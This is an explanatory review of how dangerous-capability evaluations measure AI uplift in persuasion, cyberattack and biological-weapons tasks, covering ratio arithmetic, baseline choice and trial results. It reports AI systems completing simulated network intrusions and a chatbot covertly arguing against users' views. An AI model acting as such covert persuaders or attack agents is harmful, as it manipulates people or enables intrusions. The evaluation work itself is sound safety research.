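# Common metrics for comparing AI capability in persuasion, cyberattack and biological weapons

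## What the three kinds of test measure and what a shared scale would need

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI systems for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. AI companies run them before releasing a model, government institutes run their own, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs. These abilities include persuasion, cyberattack and help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than a hundred experts contributed, treats all three as forms of malicious use.

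Each field measures AI capability differently. Persuasion researchers report points of opinion change, security researchers report the share of hacking tasks a model solved, and biosecurity researchers report the share of questions it answered or of laboratory steps people finished with its help. These numbers don't show whether a given model is more dangerous when used for persuasion or for hacking. A common metric would allow that comparison. The candidates are how much better people do with the AI than without it, how long a skilled human would need for the same work, how much it costs to cause a given harm, how many deaths or dollars of damage to expect, and which level a model reaches on a graded scale or how it compares with human experts.

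### What testers score now

Benchmarks and randomised controlled trials produce most of the numbers. In a benchmark, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and grade its outputs. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI. Because only chance decided who got the AI, researchers can attribute a difference in average results to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between grading a model's outputs and measuring an effect on people.

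Neither design can include actually making a pathogen, so researchers use a proxy task, which is safe but requires similar skills. Bengio and colleagues give synthesising a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. A biology score therefore measures performance on the proxy, and using it to judge the ability to make a pathogen assumes that the skills carry over.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could in principle resist. The definition covers rational persuasion, which works through evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts. It excludes threats, which count as coercion. The usual scores don't separate the two kinds of persuasion, so a one-point rise in agreement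 counts the same whether it came from a sound argument or a made-up statistic.

Persuasion tests usually measure a shift in agreement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a policy stance from 0 to 100, had them chat by text with an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. The score is the average shift minus that of a control group who chatted about something non-political. Ordinary crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. Other experiments count the actions people take. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions, which raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments.

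A field experiment from November 2026 shows that one result can be expressed in several units. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion in the sample), which is 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, 0.49 points, or 21 percentage points.

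Cyber capability here means the offensive skill of finding weaknesses in computer systems, exploiting them, and combining the exploits into an intrusion. The benchmarks differ mostly in how much of this process they cover. Capture-the-flag exercises are self-contained puzzles in which finding a hidden token proves success. Other benchmarks have the model reproduce a known flaw in real software. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to start from a first foothold and move through one machine after another. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more realistic sets of tasks. The best of the six systems in its mid-2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex coding agent, solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those on spreading through an internal network.

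AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, scores models on its cyber ranges by how many steps they complete and how often they complete all of them. Among models released up to February 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. In later testing, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts. Unlike a well-defended company, the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, which makes them easier to attack.

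Biological-weapons capability means being able to help someone obtain, make or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. Testers measure it in three ways, each closer to the real act than the last. They ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of specialists, they have people write plans that experts judge for feasibility, and they have people attempt laboratory work and record how far they get. In a test of the first kind, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. The three methods can give different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet, but that a 153-person laboratory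 trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

### From capability to harm

A test score sits a long way from a harm, and the distance differs by domain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break it into four factors that multiply:

$$\text{harm per year} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

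AI can change any of the four terms in the formula. Company safety policies mostly set their thresholds at an earlier step, what the model can do, which Murray and colleagues call only the source of the risk. Adding the model and its user to the start of the formula gives five steps: what the model can do, what a particular actor can do with it, how many attempts follow, how many succeed, and what damage results.

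Three hypothetical cases illustrate the links. A political campaign uses chatbots to shift a close election. A moderately skilled criminal gang attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. A lone attacker with some scientific training tries to start an epidemic.

| Link | Election | Ransomware | Epidemic | Metrics that sit here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Persuasiveness in a test chat | Hacking tasks solved | Questions answered | Benchmark scores, time horizon, capability levels, expert rankings |
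| What the actor can do | Campaign staff with the AI | Gang with the AI | Novice with the AI | Uplift |
| Attempts | Conversations voters really have | Firms attacked | People who try at all | None directly |
| Successes | Votes changed | Firms that pay or lose data | Outbreaks started | Cost per effect |
| Harm | A result that would have gone the other way | Money lost | Deaths | Expected annual harm |

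In the last column, the time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Cost per effect is the total spending per unit of a stated outcome, such as one changed vote. It belongs with successes, though it also affects the link above, because cheaper attacks lead to more attacks.

The chain can break at any step. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, it broke largely at attempts. The chatbot had instructions to bring up basic income, and the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to help, but 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which the policy came up. To overturn a 10,000-vote margin in an election, a campaign must get 5,001 voters to switch sides. At 21 points per open conversation, it needs about 24,000 conversations. At 1 point per stealth user, it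 needs half a million users for eight weeks, and even that may be too few, since the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Both calculations assume that the effect on a hypothetical vote on basic income would carry over to a real vote for a candidate. The harm also doesn't grow smoothly, because the winner changes only when the 5,001st voter switches.

Ransomware attempts are common and each loss is limited, so total damage rises roughly in proportion to the number of successes. Very few people try to cause an epidemic, and each attempt has a small chance of success, but a single success could kill so many people that it would far outweigh the other harms. There is also almost no record against which to calibrate estimates of this risk, though Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper bound on it. The same increase in test scores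 could therefore correspond to very different increases in harm across the three cases.

### When "twice as much" means something

Much of the argument over common metrics is about ratios, such as whether a model is twice as dangerous as its predecessor or five times as helpful in one domain as in another. Only some scales support such statements. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it with familiar instruments.

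An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, talc is 1 and diamond is 10, but diamond is not ten times as hard, and the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, which no longer have a ratio of two. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so ten kilograms is twice as heavy as five, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

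*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements the same way. A leaderboard position is ordinal. A capability score that a statistical model infers from many test answers is at best interval, because its zero is set by convention. Training time and energy use are ratio quantities. By the same reasoning, dollars, deaths and hours of expert labour are too.

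Percentage scores are easy to misread. The share of tasks solved has a real zero, so a model that scores 40% has solved twice as many of those tasks as one that scores 20%. It doesn't follow that it has twice the ability, because the tasks are not equal portions of ability. The 22 steps in that best run on the company-network range were 69% of the steps, but by AISI's estimate they represented only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) an expert would need for the whole attack. The score also depends on how much help the examiner gives. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more concrete hints, its score on web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0%.

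Opinion scales have a worse version of the problem, since there is no particular reason to think that moving someone from 5 to 6 on an agreement scale takes the same change of mind as moving them from 6 to 7. Velez and colleagues' results show open persuasion to be about ten times stronger than stealth persuasion when measured in standard deviations, but twenty-one times stronger when measured in hypothetical votes. Some of that gap is noise in the small stealth estimate, and some comes from converting a graded opinion into a yes-or-no vote.

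Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme for decades, and Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objected to building it into statistical software. The limited use of the scheme here doesn't depend on resolving that dispute, because a claim of "twice as much" isn't about the AI if a harmless change of units makes it false.

### Five tests for a common metric

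Evaluators could agree on a shared unit without having to find one in nature. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales rest on consensus and convenient reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Whether an agreed unit would be useful depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the unit mean the same in all three domains? A dollar of damage does. A percentage point doesn't: a point of agreement, of tasks solved and of laboratory participants who finish have only the symbol in common. Dividing one score by another makes the units cancel, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends an uplift ratio partly for that reason, but a number without a unit can still hide different things underneath.

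2. Does it have a usable zero? Zero has to stand for none of the thing, or ratios mean nothing. It also has to stay out of the denominator. If unaided novices never succeed at a task, no multiple of their success rate exists.

3. Can anyone measure it today? Researchers can observe a chat or a range attack. They can't observe deaths from an epidemic that hasn't happened, and for those they turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. An estimate of that kind may be the best available, but it is a different sort of evidence from a count.

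4. Does it track harm? A bigger number ought to go with more damage, and sometimes it doesn't. In the petition experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the AI moved attitudes and how many signatures it won (r = 0.05 across fifteen conditions). The information-heavy strategy that did best on attitudes did worst on signatures. Anyone who ranked the strategies by attitude change would have picked the wrong one for getting people to act.

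5. Whose capability does it describe? It might be the model's alone, or that of a novice, an expert or a state using it. CSIS pictures each actor as arriving with part of a ladder already built and the AI as adding rungs, so the same model can carry one actor to the top and leave another near the ground. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a related argument: uplift is poorly defined and hard to turn into a measurement, and the concept gets clearer once there is a described actor in view, with motives and resources. Even so, the paper calls the context too variable, and it favours a detailed account of how the AI changes people's behaviour over a single yes-or-no test for uplift. The person or group against whom a study measures the AI's contribution, with stated skills and tools, is the baseline actor. Some AI systems now carry out long stretches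 of an attack with no human at the keyboard, and for them a metric defined by the improvement in a person's performance has no person to refer to.

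## Uplift over a human baseline: definition and arithmetic

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, but some organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while AISI uses the word to mean help for bad actors attempting real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

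Vaccaro, Song and colleagues make an explicit proposal for a common uplift metric in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Their uplift ratio is

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. They also define a synergy ratio, which divides by whichever did better alone, the people or the AI:

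$$S = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

Calculating U and S requires an experiment with three conditions. In the first, participants work without AI but with search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, so that the baseline isn't artificially low. In the second, other participants work with the AI through the kind of interface they would have in real life. In the third, the AI does the task alone, which shows whether the humans added anything. Suppose people alone score 20, the AI alone scores 50, and people with the AI also score 50. Then U is 2.5 but S is 1, which is what you would expect if participants simply passed on the model's answers. If people with the AI score 60, U is 3 and S is 1.2, so the combination did better than either did alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links this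 kind of synergy to error correction, which requires people to catch some of the AI's mistakes and the AI to catch some of theirs.

The same experiment can have a high uplift ratio and a low synergy ratio. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (Campero, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2022) collects 79 results on people working with computers. The largest synergy ratio was 1.36, and in over half the cases the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, on editing food ingredients, people alone were right 17% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and people with the AI 35%. People with the AI were therefore right about twice as often as people alone, an uplift ratio of about 2.1 and the highest in the collection, but less than half as often as the AI alone, a synergy ratio of 0.47 and the second lowest. A modest uplift ratio may therefore reflect users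 who ignore good advice, and it can rise without any change to the model if they start following that advice.

### Does cancelling the units make domains comparable?

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio mainly because non-specialists can understand it and it has no units. They argue that the proportional improvement remains comparable across tasks, domains and studies, whether a study measures accuracy, items processed per minute or a quality score.

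The units cancel, but the conclusion holds only if the performance scale has a true zero, the baseline is not zero, and equal proportional gains matter equally.

On comparability, Vaccaro and colleagues cite *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* by Campero and colleagues, but that paper's supplement is more cautious. According to the supplement, even percentages don't strictly have the "real 0" that a ratio needs, since a student who gets 0% on a test may still know something about the subject. The supplement still uses ratios for percentages and rating scales because they often prove useful. That is a reasonable defence of using ratios to summarise many studies, but it doesn't establish that a ratio of 2 in persuasion is the same size as a ratio of 2 in hacking.

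Hedges' g, like a ratio, has no units. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses it to measure synergy. Unlike a ratio, it does not need a true zero, but it depends on how much the participants vary. A ten-point gain gives a g of about 1 if the standard deviation is 10, and about 0.5 if it is 20. A study of very similar students would therefore report more uplift than a study of the general public, even if everyone in both gained ten points.

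The harm formula of Murray and colleagues provides a better argument for the ratio. Probability of success is one factor in the formula, so if AI doubles it and changes nothing else, expected harm doubles. U is then the factor by which AI multiplies an existing risk, but it does not indicate how large that risk was.

### Ratio against difference

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 1% to 10% on one task and from 50% to 90% on another.

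| Measure | 1% to 10% | 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 10 | 1.8 |
| Gain in percentage points | 9 | 40 |
| Factor by which failures fall | 1.1 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 9 |
| AI users per extra success | 11 | 2.5 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a 50% success rate is odds of 1 and a 90% success rate is odds of 9. The AI helps far more on the first task when measured by the uplift ratio, but far more on the second when measured by the difference. The odds ratios for the two tasks are similar. All three measures are calculated correctly, and only the difference is expressed in percentage points.

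Real data show the same reversal. In the collection by Campero and colleagues, AI raised people's success at labelling car scratches from 51% to 59%, and their sensitivity in classifying endoscopic images from 93% to 96%. The plain ratio is higher for car scratches (1.16, against 1.03 for endoscopy), but the supplement's odds-based ratio is higher for endoscopy (1.75, against 1.40 for car scratches). The supplement suggests that the odds version suits cases where the last few failures are both hard to remove and important, such as accidents or deaths.

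The choice between a ratio and a difference can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference. The framework, built at Amazon to evaluate uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning, requires a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the metric's range, or 10 points on a percentage scale. The rise from 1% to 10% is tenfold but only 9 points, so it passes the first threshold and just misses the second. The rise from 50% to 90% is 1.8-fold and 40 points, so it fails the first but easily meets the size requirement of the second.

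They also disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed risks. Gupta and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many. They also require a gain both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

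A ratio of success rates also has a ceiling. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so U can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) work this out for medical statistics in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*: the maximum is 10 when the baseline is 10%, 5 when it is 20%, 2 when it is 50% and 1.25 when it is 80%. An easy task can therefore rule out a large ratio before the study begins. If more than a fifth of unaided participants succeed, even a perfect AI can't reach U = 5.

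The ratio is noisy for a hard task because few people in the baseline group succeed, and the denominator depends on them. Chao and colleagues give an example with 30 successes out of 60 in one group and 5 out of 60 in the baseline group. The ratio is 6, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 14.4. The upper end exceeds 12, the highest ratio possible with the observed baseline. If two fewer people had succeeded in the baseline group, the ratio would have risen from 6 to 10, but the difference would have risen only from 42 percentage points to 45.

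Medical guidelines recommend reporting both the absolute difference and the ratio. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT standard for trial reports, explains that ratios tend to stay more stable when the baseline risk changes, which makes them easier to apply to a new population, but that a ratio alone can overstate an effect when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

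Ratios may not be equally stable for AI. If a model raises everyone who uses it to about the same success rate, say 60%, the ratio is 12 for someone who started at 5% and 1.2 for someone who started at 50%. The final success rate would then be the stable quantity. A difference is also incomplete on its own. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points over people working alone, but a 20-point gain is a ratio of 3 from a baseline of 10% and only 1.3 from a baseline of 60%. Reporting both success rates avoids the problem, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

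### When the baseline is zero, or the zero is arbitrary

When the baseline is zero, Vaccaro and colleagues write U = ∞ and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has enabled someone to do harm they couldn't do at all without it. They think this warrants the highest level of scrutiny.

An infinite uplift ratio flags something important, but infinite ratios can't be ranked against each other. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite whether 1 or 90 people in 100 succeed with it. An infinite ratio can also arise by chance. Suppose 6 of 30 people succeed with the AI and 0 of 30 without it. If the true unaided success rate were 5%, a group of 30 would still produce no successes about one time in five, and the real ratio would be nearer 4 than infinity. The ratio also depends on how strictly the study defines success, because a participant who gets halfway scores zero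 under pass-or-fail grading and above zero with partial credit.

The task behind an infinite ratio may be harmless. Campero and colleagues had 50 people who couldn't program write code for web pages with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The participants did about as well as professional programmers. Neither they nor the model could have done the job alone, so the formula gives infinite uplift.

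Attitude scales have the opposite problem. They have a zero, but its position is arbitrary, so the same change in attitude can produce different ratios. Suppose a conversation moves a person's support for a policy from 60 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratio is 1.17. If the same scale runs from −50 to +50, with zero as neutral, the person moves from 10 to 20 and the ratio is 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratio is 1.13.

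Persuasion researchers can get around this by measuring performance as the shift in attitude. A shift of zero means no persuasion, so a persuader who moves people by 10 points has moved them twice as far as one who moves them by 5, provided both use the same attitude scale and start with similar audiences. However, most participants in a persuasion trial are the targets, whereas participants in a biology or hacking trial are the potential attackers. The AI might increase the abilities of the campaigner who wants to persuade those targets, so to calculate U as Vaccaro and colleagues define it, a study would have to compare campaigners who have the AI with campaigners who don't.

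### Choosing the baseline actor

The denominator depends on who the people are and what they have to work with. In the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI systems were about 2.8 times as persuasive as ordinary crowd workers and 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. These ratios compare an AI with a human, so they aren't uplift in the strict sense. If the baseline were a static message, such as a leaflet, the denominator would be the leaflet's effect. If the baseline were no message, the denominator would be zero.

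Biology studies involve the same choice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet and with experts, and each comparison gives a different ratio for the same AI. Gupta and colleagues set lower and upper limits on their actor's background. Participants in the biological part must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology, but must not have finished a biology degree.

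Uplift also depends on what the actor already has. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions, which a single figure for "novices with AI" would have hidden.

The baseline also depends on which tools count as ordinary. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people experienced in running such trials, one of whom said, "It's always relative to something." Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, and search engines now have AI built in, so even plain internet access includes some AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that developers may for this reason define the control condition as "2023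 level online resources". It also warns that participants in the control group can use a chatbot at home.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured ratio shrinks. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with it, so the true ratio is 4. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses an equally good AI, the group's success rate rises to 17.5% and the measured ratio falls to 2.3.

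A baseline frozen at a past date measures everything AI has added since then, while a moving baseline measures what a particular release adds to what people can already get. If a novice succeeds 5% of the time with the internet alone, and three successive models raise this to 10%, 20% and 40%, each model has a ratio of 2 against the step before it, but the last has a ratio of 8 against the internet alone. A regulator who acted only at U = 5 and always used the moving baseline would not act on any of these models. One of the interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A company deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably want the ratio against the moving baseline, but it can't replace the ratio against the frozen one.

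The numerator also depends on who takes part. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most laboratory studies will recruit college students, who are already motivated and know how to use AI. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they have to guess how closely their volunteers resemble attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies state in advance, and where possible vary, how familiar participants are with the model, what tools are built around it and whether anyone has specialised it for the task.

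### Equal ratios on unequal tasks

Even if all the problems above were solved, two threats with the same uplift could differ greatly in how much damage AI adds, because the ratio leaves out the number of attempts, the starting probability of success and the damage from each success. Suppose two studies with well-chosen baseline actors, one on ransomware and one on epidemics, both find U = 2. In the ransomware study, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, AI raises their success rate from 10% to 20%, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The AI adds 1,000 successes and $100 million of damage a year. In the epidemic study, there is one attempt a year, AI raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a success costs $1 trillion. The AI adds $1 billion of expected damage a year, ten times as much. I've invented these figures, but any realistic ones would raise the same difficulty.

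Measured uplift also depends on how much of a task is tested. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an unaided person completes each one half the time. If AI raises the success rate at every stage to 75%, the uplift ratio for each stage is 1.5. But success for the whole attack rises from about 6% to 32%, a ratio of about 5. A review of the proposal on PREreview, a site for open reviews of new papers, makes the related criticism that the framework treats tasks as fairly separate units, whereas a model might help with a harmful project through many small, innocent-looking steps over days or weeks.

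Researchers can't run most dangerous tasks, so they measure uplift on proxy tasks. A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that if the test environment isn't realistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody tested. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, where experts judged how likely the written plans were to work but nobody carried them out.

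Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies by measuring how similar they are to the tasks they stand for. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering its risks and the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires. A formula turns two descriptions into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks, see how well uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target, and estimate how similar a proxy has to be before its results are trustworthy.

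This requires measuring uplift on the target tasks, but researchers use proxies because they can't safely do that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose starting with safe tasks that resemble each other and extending the findings to dangerous ones later. That could establish, for example, whether uplift in planning an experiment predicts uplift in performing it with harmless bacteria. The last step, from harmless work to a real weapon, would remain an extrapolation.

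Their standard for a good proxy is also unsettled. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (R² > 0.25), which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. In the appendix's worked example, a protein-synthesis proxy has a similarity of 0.78 to a task about acquiring biological materials, and the formula gives it an 88% chance of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the formula's parameters for illustration. With those parameters, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance, so the 88% is not evidence that the proxy works.

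The similarity formula needs separate weights for each domain, which also limits comparisons between domains. Vaccaro and colleagues leave a version that would transfer between biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation to future research. Their review of nine published evaluations gives uplift ratios for five, all on biological tasks.

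## What uplift trials have found in biology, cyber and persuasion

The uplift ratios in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues run from 0.94 to 2.5. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Task and tester | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon (Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Not given | 2.1* |
| The same kind of plan (Anthropic, for Claude 4) | Not given | Claude Opus 4: 2.5*; Claude Sonnet 4: 1.7; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.5 |
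| Reconstructing a virus (Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5) | Not given | Claude Opus 4.5: 1.97; Claude Opus 4: 1.82; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.32 |
| Research tasks for creating a biological threat (OpenAI) | 100 people | 1.15 |
| Planning a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |

These tests score the quality of participants' work, so a ratio of 2 means twice the score, not twice as many working weapons. The ratio can also vary between tests of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 when Anthropic first tested it on acquisition plans, and 1.5 when it was retested alongside newer models. The model hadn't changed, so the drop came from the participants, the details of the test or chance.

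Four more evaluations in the review have no published ratio. One is the review's only cyber study, in which 62 volunteers at Meta attempted a hacking challenge. The review contains nothing on persuasion. Larger trials now exist in all three domains, although the persuasion trials don't measure uplift in the strict sense.

### Biology at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields like English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3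 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio is about 3.4.

The gain from AI varied widely between tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4. On a test about human pathogens it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, a smaller ratio (4.0) but a larger gain in percentage points. Experts who had only the internet scored lower than novices with AI on both tests (22.2% and 31.0%), but higher on a molecular biology test (32.5% to 25.3%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

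The models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the people using AI. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early, so some of the novices' advantage may come from answers they looked up.

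The evidence is also weaker than 57 participants would suggest. The same ten people produced all the results on written and multiple-choice questions, and they alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order. The gain from 5% to 17% is too large for these limitations to fully explain, but ten people are a small sample for estimating what novices in general can do.

### Biology in the laboratory

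*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps novices with physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

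Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The target was a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent marker. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.

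The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

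Even so, the result was surprising, because subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25 and a gain of 15 percentage points. The ratio lies inside the trial's interval, but the trial rules out a gain that large. Calculated from the numbers who succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how often people with AI would succeed.

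The results favored AI more on separate parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a ratio of 1.25 that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results overlap as evidence, because anyone who gets further on a task is counted at every step along the way.

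Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The estimated ratio for a typical laboratory task was about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little with individual tasks and probably didn't triple the chance of success, but its effect on the whole workflow remains uncertain.

### Why the two kinds of biology result differ

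In a computer-based test, a person can submit work the AI has done. About 80% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues got direct answers to key questions, and a copied answer earns full marks. In the laboratory trial, participants had to keep cells alive themselves, which meant learning manual techniques and judging by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

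Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. For the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most benchmark questions and use technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is incomplete.

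The trials also differ in how much the baseline group could find out for itself. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a long virology design problem, gave everyone the published paper that described the method. People with AI scored 53.4% on it and people without AI scored 58.2%, so the advantage of AI disappeared. This suggests that much of AI's help elsewhere was in finding the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

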